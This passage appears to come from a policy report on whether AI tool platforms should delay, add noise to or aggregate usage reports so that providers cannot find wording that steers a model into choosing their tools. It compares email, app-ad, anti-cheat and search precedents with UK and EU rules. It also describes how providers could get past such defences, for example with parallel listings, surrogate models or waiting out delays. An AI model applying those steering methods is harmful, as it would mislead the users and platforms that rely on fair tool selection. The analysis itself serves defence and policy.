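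According to their analysis, an attack's success depends on the ratio between the defender's noise and the size of the changes the attacker tries. An attacker can therefore respond by making larger changes. When one attack, NES, used changes as large as the noise, it almost never failed on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos. But larger changes also give the attacker a cruder idea of which direction to go in. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photos, making the changes five times as large raised the failure rate of two attacks from about 5% to between 23% and 26%. A steering provider can likewise rewrite a whole description instead of changing one word. It won't learn which words helped, but the effect may be large enough to detect despite the noise.

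The attacker can also send the same photo several times and average the scores. Qin and colleagues gave each attack a fixed limit of 10,000 queries, so repeating a photo more often left fewer queries for trying new changes. The table shows how often two of the attacks failed.

| Attack and photos | One reading per change | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, CIFAR-10 | 48.4% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
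| NES, ImageNet | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| Square, CIFAR-10 | 30.1% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| Square, ImageNet | 35.3% | 20.0% | 17.1% |

Averaging helped the Square attack a lot, but it helped NES only slightly on the small photos and not at all on the large ones. In theory, averaging should have limited benefits because the noise changes the photo before it reaches the classifier, so an attacker who averages many scores learns about a blurred version of the classifier, not the original. Noise in a usage report doesn't limit the attacker in this way, because an average of enough reports converges on the true selection rate. The closest equivalent to noise in the photo would be for the platform to reword each description at random before it reaches the model, a variation on the paraphrasing defence that Sneh and colleagues tested.

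Noise worked much better when combined with adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on manipulated photos. When attackers tuned their methods to the defence, the Square attack on CIFAR-10 failed 12% of the time with noise alone, 50% with adversarial training alone and 73% with both. But the defences also lowered accuracy on ordinary photos, from 96.6% with no defence to 93.6% with noise alone and 87.4% with both.

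Qin and colleagues left out attacks developed on a surrogate model, arguing that outsiders can rarely get the training data needed to build a good one. That argument is weaker for tool descriptions, which often transfer well between models. A platform also can't add noise to a provider's own surrogate.

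## Delaying and aggregating reports

Delaying and aggregating reports can slow a provider down without falsifying any figures. Delay holds back a correct figure, while aggregation hides which version, listing or kind of request produced it. A provider can overcome noise by averaging more reports and can overcome delay by waiting. It has to change how it experiments to overcome aggregation, for example by keeping its text unchanged for a whole reporting period.

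### Why a delay often adds a cost instead of multiplying it

Theorists study this kind of trial and error with a model called the multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. In each round, a player chooses one of K options and receives a reward, without knowing beforehand which option pays best on average. For the weather provider, the options are K descriptions, a round is one relevant request, and the reward is 1 if the model picks the tool and 0 if it doesn't. The player's regret is the reward it loses, on average, by not choosing the best option every time:

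regret = Σ Δᵢ × Tᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the gap between the average reward of option i and that of the best option, and Tᵢ is the expected number of times the player chooses option i.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out what happens when the rewards become known only later. If each option's average reward stays the same, then:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ × Gᵢ

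Gᵢ is the largest number of results for option i that the player is waiting for at any one time, again on average. To prove this, Joulani and colleagues take an ordinary learning method designed for instant results and add a queue of results for each option. When the method selects option i, the player gives it the next result from that queue. If the queue is empty, the player keeps choosing option i until a result arrives. Because the averages don't change, old results are as good as new ones, and the method learns just what it would have learned without the delay. The only waste is the extra choices the player makes while waiting, which never outnumber the outstanding results.

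Suppose the weather provider has two descriptions, with true selection rates of 20% and 25%, and the model considers its tool 10,000 times a day. With a 30-day delay, the provider would be waiting for up to 300,000 results. Even if all those requests used the worse description, the provider would lose 0.05 × 300,000 = 15,000 calls. The better description would get about 912,500 calls in a year, so this one-time loss is less than 2% of a year's calls.

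Delay hurts the player more if rewards can change in any way over time, which theorists call the adversarial case, because an old result may then be a poor guide to current rewards. For this case, Joulani and colleagues use a method that runs G + 1 copies of the learner when up to G results can be outstanding. Each copy waits for its own results before choosing again, so it sees only a fraction of the rounds. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as it often does, the delay multiplies the guaranteed limit on regret by √(G + 1), which is a factor of ten with 99 results outstanding. Joulani and colleagues believed that no method could avoid this multiplicative effect, but they could prove this only for players who learn every option's reward in each round.

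A tool market probably lies between the two cases, since rivals edit their listings and the platform replaces its models. Delay may therefore be more effective if it lasts longer than the platform keeps each model. If the platform updates its model every month and holds reports back for two months, each report describes a model no longer in use. The provider would still benefit from lessons that transfer between models, and the surrogate experiments suggest that most do.

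### Learning from combined totals

Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, make the player's task harder. Each reward arrives after a random delay, and the player sees only the sum of the rewards that happen to arrive in each round. It doesn't know which choices produced them, or how many. Their method gets around this by switching rarely:

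1. Use each option for a long stretch.
2. Average the totals that arrive during the stretch. If it is long compared with the delay, most of the rewards come from the current option.
3. Drop every option whose average is below the best one by more than a set tolerance.
4. Halve the tolerance and start again, after a "bridge period" in which the player uses one of the remaining options and ignores the results. This keeps late rewards from the last phase out of the next one.

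For T rounds and an average delay of E[τ], the regret grows no faster than:

√(K × T × log K) + K × E[τ]

The first term is about as large as it would be with instant, separate results. The second is the loss caused by the delay, and it is no larger than when the player knows which choice earned each reward. Over a long enough period, a careful player therefore loses almost nothing extra from this kind of aggregation.

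A provider may not be willing to wait long enough, though. If a round is a day, K × E[τ] is 300 days for ten descriptions and a 30-day average delay, so the added loss could be most of the total over a single year. The formula also requires the player to know an upper limit on the delay, and that limit can be at most √(T/K), or about six days for ten descriptions over a year. For longer delays, Pike-Burke and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, with a somewhat larger second term. A platform could make the delay unpredictable and keep its length secret, but a provider could then assume a long delay and wait longer than it needs to.

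The method works only because the player decides when to switch. If something else changed the options, the player could not work out which option earned which reward. A provider is in the same position because it chooses when to edit its description.

### Ten revisions of the weather tool

Both theorems assume that the list of options exists from the start, so neither covers a provider that writes each description in response to the last result. This difference matters a lot for delay. The table shows how long the weather provider would need to get results for ten revisions if it can edit once a day and relies on the platform's reports.

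| Reports | Each revision responds to the last result | All ten written in advance | Ten listings at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, no delay | 10 days | 10 days | 1 day |
| Daily, 30 days late | 310 days | 40 days | 31 days |
| Weekly totals | 70 days | 70 days | 7 days |
| Monthly totals | 300 days | 300 days | 30 days |

A 30-day delay greatly slows a provider that waits for each result, but has much less effect on one that prepares its revisions beforehand, publishes a new version every day and matches the reports to the versions when they arrive. A provider that mixes the two strategies also does fairly well. If it writes five versions, waits for the results and then writes five more, it finishes in 70 days.

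Monthly totals don't have this weakness, because the provider needs ten different totals to separate ten versions. But monthly totals are more precise, because each covers 300,000 requests instead of 10,000. The typical sampling error falls from 0.4 points to 0.07 points, which is small enough to detect a gain of half a point. Monthly reports therefore slow down a provider looking for large gains, but they let a patient provider find small gains that a daily report would miss.

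Parallel listings defeat both measures. A provider could publish the same forecasts under ten names, each with a different description, and get ten results from every round of reports. It might not even need the reports, because it can count each listing's calls on its own server. All ten listings face the same demand, even during a storm, so if one receives twice as many calls as another, its wording is probably better. The search step could still favour some listings, and a listing's position matters too, but the provider no longer needs to know how many requests there were.

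A platform could combine the ten listings into one report, but this would not affect the server's records. The platform would have to refuse duplicate listings instead. Even then, a provider with several different tools could test a phrase on each, although differences in demand would make the comparison less reliable.

No reporting schedule does much to stop a provider that is content with one rewrite. If that rewrite works as well as ToolTweak's first one did on DeepSeek, the provider has most of its gain on the first day, whenever the report arrives. A delay could keep the provider from learning that a rewrite had failed, but it would still see a large drop in calls in its own log.

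### Gmail's reports to bulk senders

Aggregation often comes with a reporting threshold, a minimum count below which the platform publishes no figure. Thresholds mostly discourage small providers from running parallel tests. Suppose a platform reports on a listing only if the listing receives at least 1,000 calls a week. A provider with 14,000 weekly calls can split them evenly among ten listings and still get ten reports. A provider with 1,400 weekly calls gets a report if it has a single listing, but none if it splits its calls the same way.

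Gmail uses both measures when it tells bulk senders how many people have marked their emails as spam. According to Google's *Feedback Loop*, a sender adds up to four labels to each email, identifying things such as the campaign, the customer and the type of mail. Google counts complaints separately for each label. It reports on a label only if that day's traffic contained enough emails with the label, enough distinct complaints and an unusually high spam rate. It also tells senders not to use labels unique to each message.

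The purpose is to help email companies find abusive customers without exposing the people who complain. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, explains that Gmail doesn't send individual complaints, to protect its users from tracking by spammers and data brokers. The stated aims don't include slowing down a sender who is testing different wordings.

Counting each label separately weakens the link between an email and its result. A sender might learn that one campaign and one customer's mail each drew many complaints, but not how that customer's mail did within the campaign. The sender can restore this link by creating a label for the combination of campaign and customer, which Google explicitly allows. It could presumably also give two wordings their own labels and compare them, if both drew enough complaints.

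But the rule about unusual rates limits what the sender can learn. A spammer who has brought complaints down to a normal level stops getting reports and can't use them to lower complaints further. Under a similar rule, tool providers would receive reports of an unusually high number of failed calls, but not of an ordinary or rising selection rate.

Delaying and aggregating reports gives honest senders slower and vaguer warnings. SendGrid, an email delivery company, warns customers in *Google Feedback Loop (Spam Complaints)* that they won't know who complained and probably won't learn of a problem until SendGrid contacts them. By then, email providers may already be blocking or slowing their messages. Google's description of the system includes no test of its effect on spammers, so its value as a defence against trial and error is unknown.

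### Apple's delayed advertising reports

Apple combines delay, aggregation and thresholds in its system for measuring ads for apps. When someone installs an app after seeing an ad, the device sends the advertising network a short report called a postback. It can include a conversion value, which the app's developer uses to record what the person did next, such as finishing a tutorial or buying a subscription.

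*How SKAdNetwork 4 works*, a guide from the ad measurement company Adjust, gives the timing for one version of the system. The device sends up to three postbacks, covering days 0–2, 3–7 and 8–35 after the person first opens the app. It adds a random delay of 24 to 48 hours to the first and 24 to 144 hours to the others, so the last may arrive six weeks after the app's first use. A developer can close a period early to get its postback sooner, but then can't update the value in that period.

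The amount of detail depends on which of Apple's four tiers the crowd's size falls into. Adjust explains that the tier depends on the app or website that showed the ad, the advertised app and the number that identifies the ad's source. The table is based on *SKAdNetwork Data* by Branch, another measurement company.

| Tier | First postback | Second and third postbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (smallest crowd) | Source number | None |
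| 1 | Source number, coarse value | Source number, coarse value |
| 2 | Source number, exact value | Source number, coarse value |
| 3 (largest crowd) | Source number, exact value, where the ad appeared | Source number, coarse value |

An exact value has 64 possibilities and carries at most 6 bits of information. A coarse value is low, medium or high and carries at most 1.6 bits. Apple's *SKAdNetwork 4 release notes* explain that the source number in a postback can also shrink from four digits to three or two, depending on the tier. If a network used two digits for the campaign and the other two for the wording of the ad, a small campaign could lose the digits for the wording. The network would then know that the campaign had produced an installation, but not which wording had persuaded the person.

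The random delay also mixes the results of different versions, since postbacks from before and after a change can arrive on the same day. Advertisers handle this with something like Pike-Burke and colleagues' bridge period. Branch's *What happens when we change our SKAN conversion value configuration?* describes a cool-down period after developers change what their conversion values mean. At the time, Facebook required users of one of its tools to pause their campaigns for three days before making such a change.

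The threshold also discourages parallel tests. Airbridge's *Considerations for SKAN 3.0 Postbacks*, a guide to an earlier version, tells advertisers to run a few campaigns on selected channels, widen their audiences, and wait at least 72 hours before looking at the data, because otherwise more of the values may come back empty. According to AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, advertisers can't calculate how many installations they need because Apple hasn't disclosed the threshold. AdExchanger also wrote that missing values in the earlier version made campaign optimisation "extremely difficult".

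That judgement is the closest thing here to evidence that such a system slows trial and error, but it is a trade journalist's opinion, not an experimental result. Apple built the system for a different purpose. *Using AdAttributionKit to measure app ad performance* explains that the thresholds and delays make it harder to match data to a particular person or device. *Measuring ad performance with AdAttributionKit* also promotes the system as a way to find out which campaigns work best. Apple has since added more location data and let developers adjust some of the rules for crediting ads, as its engineers explained in a 2025 presentation.

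### Delayed bans in online games

Online game companies use delay against people who are trying to beat a defence. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, uses a system called Valve Anti-Cheat to look for cheating software on players' computers. According to Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat*, the system flags an account as soon as it finds a cheat, but the player sees no sign of this for a variable period, usually a few days or more. Even then, Valve won't tell the player which program it detected, because "releasing this information would only benefit cheat developers".

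Valve also tends to ban players in waves. According to eTeknix, a technology news site, Valve has argued that this catches more people because more players will use a cheat before the ban arrives if it seems safe. One wave removed over 95,000 accounts in seven days. The delay should also make it harder for cheat developers to tell which version or feature was detected, since several versions may be in use by the time the bans begin.

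Other players have to put up with the cheating in the meantime. eTeknix blames the approach for letting cheaters flood the PC version of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. Valve may be moving away from it in at least one game, since *Has Valve finally fixed the CS2 anti-cheat?* describes *Counter-Strike 2* banning players mid-match.

Existing research offers little evidence on whether delaying bans works. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) sorts existing defences into four categories, none of which is delayed bans. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examined 80 websites that sell cheats and tested the protective software of 11 shooting games. Cheats for games with technically stronger protection cost more and were out of service more often. This is good evidence that a defence can be worthwhile without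 stopping every attacker, but it concerns the strength of the software, not the timing of bans.

A tool platform could copy the method by waiting a few weeks before removing a description that broke its rules, without naming the offending phrase. The provider would find it harder to write a version that barely passed. But the description would keep winning calls in the meantime, and a provider content with one rewrite would benefit from the delay. The platform could avoid this by quietly showing the model a neutral version during the delay, though the provider might notice the drop in calls.

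Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Valve doesn't accept appeals against these bans, although it lifts them if its own investigation finds an error. In January 2026, it reversed a small number of mistaken bans in *Counter-Strike 2*, as PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026) reports. An honest weather provider penalized by mistake wouldn't know which sentence to fix.

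### Misleading responses to suspected spammers

A Google patent goes further and describes misleading suspected spammers. Google first applied for it in 2005, and Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for search marketers, reports that two versions were approved in 2012 and 2014. The patent targets websites that try to rank higher in search results with tricks such as hidden text, repeated keywords and large numbers of artificial links.

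An ordinary search engine moves a page to its new rank as soon as it recalculates the results, so a spammer can see at once what a change achieved. The patent proposes a "rank transition function" that controls the path from the old rank to the new one. It gives two main examples:

- **Slow response.** The page's rank rises gradually and reaches its new level after about 70 days.
- **Initially inverse response.** The rank falls for about 20 days, even though the change should have improved it, then rises to its new level by about day 70.

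The search engine then watches what the website's owner does. A spammer may add more keywords or links when the rank is slow to respond, and undo the change when the rank falls. If the edits keep following the artificial movements in rank, the search engine treats this as a sign of manipulation. It can make larger or random changes to a suspicious page's rank, and lower the rank of a page it decides is spam.

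The patent describes how such a system could work, but it includes no test results and doesn't show that Google ever used the system. Search Engine Journal claims that every search marketer has experienced these transitions at some point, but odd movements in rank are weak evidence of such a system, because a page's rank can also fall when rivals improve or Google changes its methods.

For a tool platform, the inverse response would disrupt the third and fourth steps of the optimisation loop. A weather provider whose edit raised its true selection rate from 20% to 25% might see 16% for three weeks and go back to the old text. Falsifying the report would not be enough, because the provider could see on its own server that calls had risen. The platform would have to make the model pick the tool less often, and users would get a different tool for reasons unrelated to their requests.

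The deception is also much less effective once providers know about it. In both of the patent's examples, the rank settles at its true level after about 70 days. A patient provider can ignore the rank until then, so the misleading response does no more than an ordinary delay would. The provider could also prepare its next versions on a surrogate model while it waits.

The harm to honest providers is harder to avoid. An honest developer who follows OpenAI's advice on weekly reviews might also undo an edit that seemed to cause a sudden fall in usage. Suppose 50 of 1,000 providers are steering the model, and a false report of a fall leads 80% of them to reverse their edits. If 20% of the honest providers do the same, a platform that flags everyone who reverses an edit will flag 40 providers who are steering and 190 who aren't. The false report may also lead honest developers to remove good changes,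 such as a note that a weather tool covers only Europe.

A slow response with no false fall would be easier to defend. The platform could announce that every new description takes effect gradually, for example by having the model read the new text for a growing share of requests over 70 days, so no provider would receive a false signal. But corrections would take 70 days to reach everyone too, and until then some users in San Francisco would still get failed calls from the European weather tool. To avoid this, the platform could let edits that only narrow a tool's claims take effect immediately.

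Valve delays its own bans and hides what triggered them, but its guidance to game developers, *Anti-cheat and Game Bans*, recommends telling banned players clearly why they can't play. Delaying a report leaves an honest provider uninformed, but reporting a false fall in usage gives them a reason to make their product worse. A platform with strong evidence against a provider can review or remove the provider's description directly, so false reports would mostly affect providers against whom the evidence is weak.

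## What platforms disclose now, and what regulators require

In 2026, Microsoft and Google began telling website owners how often AI-written answers use their pages. Website owners are in much the same position as tool providers, since both write text that an AI system reads when it decides what to use. OpenAI tells ChatGPT app developers much less.

### What each platform reports

Microsoft launched its AI Performance report in Bing Webmaster Tools in February 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *Bing Webmaster Tools Adds AI Citation Performance Data*, the report counts how often Microsoft's assistant Copilot, Bing's AI summaries and some partners' products cite a site, and lists the cited pages. It also shows a sample of "grounding queries", the phrases the AI system used to find those pages. Since March, site owners have been able to select a phrase and see which pages the AI cited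 for it, according to Microsoft's *The AI Performance dashboard* (2026).

Google followed on 3 June with a report for site owners on AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, and AI Mode, which answers searches as a conversation. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) describes the report, which at first counted impressions, the number of times these features showed a link to the owner's site. Owners could break impressions down by page, country, device, date and hour, but the report didn't include clicks or search terms.

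On 1 December, Google started adding clicks and click-through rates to Search Console for sites worldwide (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*). It also announced "query groups", which sort searches into topics, and a figure called AI impression share, but *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) describes both as still to come.

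OpenAI has no comparable dashboard, according to the reply in *Is there an analytics dashboard for published ChatGPT Apps?* So when OpenAI tells developers to review their tool-call analytics every week, it apparently means data they collect themselves.

| Signal | ChatGPT apps | Bing | Google, June 2026 | Google, announced December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times chosen or shown | Only the developer's own log of calls | Citations | Impressions | Impressions |
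| Visits from people | Only the developer's own log | None listed | None | Clicks and click-through rate |
| Share relative to rivals | None | None listed | None | Possibly, through AI impression share |
| What people asked | Only what each call contains | Sample of search phrases, linked to pages | None | Topics, without individual searches |

A click-through rate measures how often people click on a link after the AI system has already picked the page. It therefore differs from a selection rate, which measures how often the AI picks the page in the first place. A site with 1,000 impressions and 50 clicks has a click-through rate of 5%, but its owner doesn't know whether Google's AI answered 2,000 relevant questions or 200,000. Like a tool provider's call counts, impressions record how often the AI made a selection without showing how many chances it had to do so.

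AI impression share might fill that gap, depending on what Google uses as the denominator. If it measures the share of a site's own impressions that come from AI features, it will reveal little about rivals. If it measures the share of all relevant AI answers that showed the site, it will be close to a selection rate and will reveal more than any of these platforms has shared before.

### Why the platforms leave data out

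Google's stated reasons for leaving data out of these reports are testing, privacy and stability, not manipulation. In June, Google gave the report to a limited number of sites to test it, and said it was still working out which data would help site owners most. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: We Send Billions Of Clicks To Websites Weekly Through AI Search* suggests a different reason, that Google didn't want owners to compare click-through rates from AI features with those from ordinary search.

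The timing suggests that regulation had some influence. On 2 November, Google said it had nothing to announce about adding more data, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*. Google released the click data a month later, two days before a UK rule required it. But UK law can't be the whole explanation, because Google released the data worldwide, as Merca2's *Google abre a los editores de todo el mundo los datos* (2026) points out.

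Google says it groups searches to protect privacy. Many questions to its AI features are unique, and Schwartz quotes Google as saying that its privacy standards prevent it from revealing them individually. This is plausible, since an unusual question can identify the person who asked it. Google has been more open about ordinary search. PPC Land's *Google Search Console introduces query grouping feature* describes an earlier version that let owners of sites with a large number of searches open a group and read the individual searches.

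Grouping requests by topic may also make manipulation harder, but probably not by much. In the ToolTweak experiments, an attacker with two sample requests did nearly as well as one with ten. A weather company that sees the topic "rain forecasts for hikers" can write its own sample requests.

Microsoft promotes its search phrases as a way to improve a site's results and calls the dashboard an "optimization tool". These phrases may be more useful than users' own words to a provider trying to steer the AI system. The system uses them to find candidate pages, so a page that matches them is more likely to reach the shortlist. ToolHijacker's attacker had to guess what would get a tool past the search step, whereas Bing gives website owners part of that information.

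*Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) reports that the new figures aren't yet available through the interface that other software uses to collect Search Console data. Site owners have to read them on the website or export them by hand. A company can still test a new wording every day, but it can't easily automate the whole process. This is the clearest obstacle to automated trial and error in Google's report, and it may be temporary.

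Wilson-Beales also describes an existing market for substitutes, in which many publishers pay for tools that send a fixed set of prompts to AI assistants and record which sites appear in the answers. He expects the best of these tools to focus on what Google leaves out, such as competitors' results and other assistants. Withholding a figure can therefore lead companies to sell estimates of it, which mostly help providers who can afford them.

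### The UK rule that requires usage data

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, can set rules of conduct for companies it designates as having "strategic market status". It designated Google for general search in October 2025 and imposed its first rule on 3 June 2026. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) protects publishers, which it defines as anyone who makes content available on the web.

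The rule's main purpose is to let publishers keep their content out of Google's AI features. A publisher needs data to make that choice, because sites that opt out get no traffic from those features, as Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* makes clear. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* list what the regulator expects Google to provide:

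- impressions, meaning how often AI features display the publisher's content
- clicks from those features to the publisher's site
- the click-through rate
- a way to identify visits that came from an AI feature, so that the publisher can judge their quality

Google must separate these figures from those for ordinary search, but it may combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Publishers wanted separate figures for each. Some argued that people use the two features differently, and that separate data would help publishers adapt their content. Others wanted to know which kinds of search lead Google to use their pages, how often Google's crawler visits and why, and whether visitors are people or machines.

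Google replied that people increasingly move between AI Overviews and AI Mode during one search, so separate figures would misrepresent how they search. It also argued that separate figures would be volatile and hard to compare over time, while combined figures would give publishers a steadier basis for planning. The CMA was not convinced that the rule needed more detailed data to work.

Combined figures also happen to make trial and error harder. If a new wording gains 500 impressions in AI Mode and loses 500 in AI Overviews, the total stays the same and the publisher can't see either change.

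Google and publishers also disagreed about whether Google should report on the quality of clicks. Google said publishers could already judge this with Search Console and their own software, and objected to revealing its methods when its competitors didn't have to. Some publishers wanted Google to report how long visitors stayed or how many became customers. The CMA instead chose to have Google label the visits, so that each publisher can apply its own measure of quality. The regulator expects publishers to trust their own measures more than a figure from Google.

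The labels could weaken some of the restrictions covered in earlier sections. A weekly report can be late, noisy or combined with other data, but a labelled visit reaches the publisher's server at once. The publisher can count the visit and match it to the version of the page that was live at the time. Labels don't show how often Google's AI passed over the page, so they give the publisher roughly what a tool provider already has in its own log.

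The CMA expects the data to show publishers what drives traffic and allow them to "optimise content for performance in search generative AI features", which it sees as a benefit. A publisher trying to steer the AI could use the same figures, but the CMA doesn't discuss that risk in its published reasoning on these metrics.

Google did raise manipulation in response to another proposal, which would have required it to publish measurements of its AI answers' factual accuracy. It argued that these would have no value to publishers "beyond bad actors gaming Google's systems". The CMA dropped the requirement but gave different reasons. It said that AI answers can't always be accurate, that publishing the measurements might put Google at a disadvantage if its competitors didn't do the same, and that it had seen no evidence that Google's answers were less accurate than its competitors' answers.

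Most of the rule took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has three more months to let publishers withdraw individual pages. Publishers can already use the data to check Google's claim that half of the sites with daily impressions in its AI search features get a higher click-through rate there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales found that most of the sites he checked did not, although he cautions that they aren't a fair sample of the web.

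### What Google may keep secret about ranking

The second decision covers how Google ranks results, including links in AI answers. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 17 June, requires Google to use objective and non-discriminatory ranking criteria, explain them, and give advance notice of important changes.

Publishers argued that they needed enough practical detail to understand what affects their rank and how a change might affect them. Google said it already published a lot, and asked the CMA to exempt any information that could lead to manipulation of its search results, as well as its "proxy signals", the measurements it uses to calculate ranking scores.

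The CMA largely agreed. Suppose Google decides to favour trustworthy weather sites and measures trust by counting links from national weather services. Under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, Google would have to announce that it favours trustworthy sites, but not how it measures trust. It could also withhold any other information that "could lead to manipulation of search results".

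This exemption applies only to notices about changes. The notes contain no similar exemption from the general duty to explain how ranking works in enough detail for publishers to spot possible discrimination. But the notes make the exemption easy to use. If Google withholds commercial information from a notice, it has to tell the CMA and explain why, but the notes don't say that it must do the same when it withholds information because of manipulation.

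Google must give 30 business days' notice of a change that publishers can respond to, and 15 business days' notice of a significant change that it can only explain. Google had warned that long delays could expose users to spam and malware. New spam policies can require the longer notice, so spammers may learn about six weeks ahead that Google will penalise a trick, but not how Google will detect it.

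Publishers can also ask Google to reconsider a penalty imposed by its staff, and the CMA expects a substantive reply within 14 business days in most cases. Valve's refusal to hear appeals against cheating bans would be hard to defend under such a rule. The method in Google's patent on misleading spammers could also cause difficulties, because it would lower a page's rank to see how the owner reacts rather than to reflect a loss of relevance. The CMA's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) gives Google until 17 December 2026 to comply.

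Together, the two UK decisions make Google share results with publishers but let it hide some of the methods behind them. Hiding the methods protects Google against someone who would read its formula and write a page to match, but offers little protection against trial and error, which requires only results. A platform worried about steering might therefore need to protect the kind of data that the publisher rule makes Google share.

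Neither decision applies to ChatGPT. Even Google's assistant, Gemini, is not covered by the publisher rule's data requirement when people use it separately from Search, although publishers can still withhold content from it. App stores are a closer parallel to a tool marketplace. In February 2026, the CMA accepted voluntary commitments from Apple and Google to tell developers more about how they review apps, rank them and use developers' data, according to *The tiger awakes*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe.

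### EU rules on data access and ranking

The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further than the UK rules, at least on paper. It applies to "gatekeepers", large platforms that the European Commission has designated. Article 6(10) requires gatekeepers to give businesses free access to the data that the businesses and their customers generate on the platform. The access must be "effective, high-quality, continuous and real-time", and cover combined and individual records. Personal data is included only if the person consents.

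A gatekeeper would find it hard to reconcile most of the measures in earlier sections with the wording of Article 6(10). A 30-day delay conflicts with real-time access, and providing only monthly totals conflicts with the right to individual records. Deliberate noise would conflict with the requirement that access be "high-quality". The article has no exception for data that might help someone manipulate the platform.

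But the article may not cover a tool's selection rate, the figure that its provider most lacks. It concerns data from people "engaging with the products or services" of the business that asks for it. If ChatGPT considers five weather tools and calls one, the user has engaged with that one at most. The other four providers would have a weak claim to a record of the user's request, and they couldn't calculate their selection rates without such records. The right would then mostly give a tool provider data similar to what its own server already holds.

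The article also applies only to services the Commission has designated. The Commission named the first six gatekeepers in September 2023, and OpenAI wasn't one of them. Their designated services included Google Search but no virtual assistant. In February 2024, the Commission decided not to designate Bing. The Act can cover virtual assistants and online marketplaces, so a large tool platform could come under it in future. A company can qualify automatically if it is large enough financially and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.

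An older EU law, the Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019, requires marketplaces and search engines to disclose the main factors that determine ranking, whether or not they are gatekeepers. It gives businesses no general right to usage data, and marketplaces only have to explain in their terms what data businesses can get. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing the regulation, arguing that newer laws overlapped with much of it.

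The regulation also has an exception for manipulation, but it is harder to meet than the UK's. A platform may withhold information that would "with reasonable certainty" lead to consumers being deceived or harmed through manipulation of search results. The UK notes require only that the information "could" lead to manipulation. A platform could probably meet the EU standard for the exact rules of a spam filter, but it would have more trouble showing that disclosing a weekly count of impressions was reasonably certain to harm consumers.

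### When the platform competes with its own providers

All of this matters more if the platform offers its own tools. A platform that hides selection rates from outside providers can still see them, along with every request that went to a competitor. Withholding the data would slow outside providers but not the platform's own developers.

Suppose the platform owns one of the five weather tools and receives 50,000 weather requests a day. Its developers could split the requests among different descriptions of their tool. With 1,100 requests per version, enough to distinguish a selection rate of 20% from one of 25%, they could test about 45 versions a day. An outside provider that gets a total every three months could test four versions a year.

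A ban on favouritism doesn't remove this advantage. The UK's fair-ranking rule requires Google to judge its own services by the same objective criteria as everyone else's, and the Digital Markets Act has a similar rule for gatekeepers. But in the weather example, the model could apply identical criteria to all five tools and still pick the platform's own more often, because only its developers had enough data to find the best wording.

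The UK rule also leaves Google some freedom to experiment. It doesn't cover pre-launch tests on a small share of UK search traffic. After launch, Google may exempt a new search feature from the equal-treatment requirement for up to six months if it needs that time to work out where the feature should rank. Google wanted the exemption to cover improvements to existing features too, but the CMA refused to make this automatic. One respondent, Movement for an Open Web, warned that Google could use such an exemption to exclude competitors. Google will have to report to the CMA on how it uses the exemption.

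Article 6(2) of the Digital Markets Act bars a gatekeeper from competing with businesses on its platform by using the non-public data they generate there. A tool platform could voluntarily adopt this principle by giving its own weather team the same reports that outside providers receive, with the same delays and noise. The team that runs the model would still see everything, so the platform would need to keep the two teams apart. It would also need to let an outside auditor check the separation, since other outsiders can't easily verify it themselves.

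One defence of withholding is that a platform that wants to favour its own tool has simpler ways to do it. It could instruct the model to prefer that tool, or list it first, a position that nearly always won in one of the tests by Li and colleagues. Sharing selection rates with outsiders wouldn't prevent either, but it would make the favouritism easier to notice. When the platform changed the order, every outside provider's rate would fall, even though none of them had changed its text.

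Secrecy can also discourage investment even when a platform is behaving fairly. The CMA's *Proposed Fair Ranking CR roundtable summary* says that publishers' lack of information and broad lack of trust in Google appeared to be affecting their investment decisions. A weather company that suspects ChatGPT favours a competitor may decide not to improve its app, and without a selection rate it has little way to check its suspicion.

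## What honest developers lose, and which data can be shared safely

The fourth premise in the case for withholding is that honest developers lose less than users and competitors gain. Developers use usage data to find failures, correct descriptions and decide whether a tool deserves more investment. Finding and fixing failures requires little information about rivals, but deciding whether to invest may require a lot.

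### Fixing tools from records of past tasks

*AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Netflix that improves tools by studying traces. A trace is a record of what an AI agent did on a task, including the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. A coding agent reads the traces and a verdict on whether each task succeeded, looks for recurring failures, and edits the tools' descriptions or code. For example, if a phone company's tool reports a customer's data use and plan limit, the coding agent might edit it to also return the amount left, so the agent using the tool doesn't have to work that out.

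The researchers tested AT-AT on simulated customer service tasks. They gave it traces from one set of tasks, then ran each task in a second set 30 times with the old tools and 30 times with the new ones. The table shows how often the agent completed tasks in the second set.

| Tools | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.2% | 77.0% | 29.5% |
| Edited by AT-AT | 59.2% | 74.7% | 36.8% |
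| Edited without any traces | 50.3% | 75.4% | 30.4% |
| Only descriptions edited | 51.3% | 74.1% | 31.2% |

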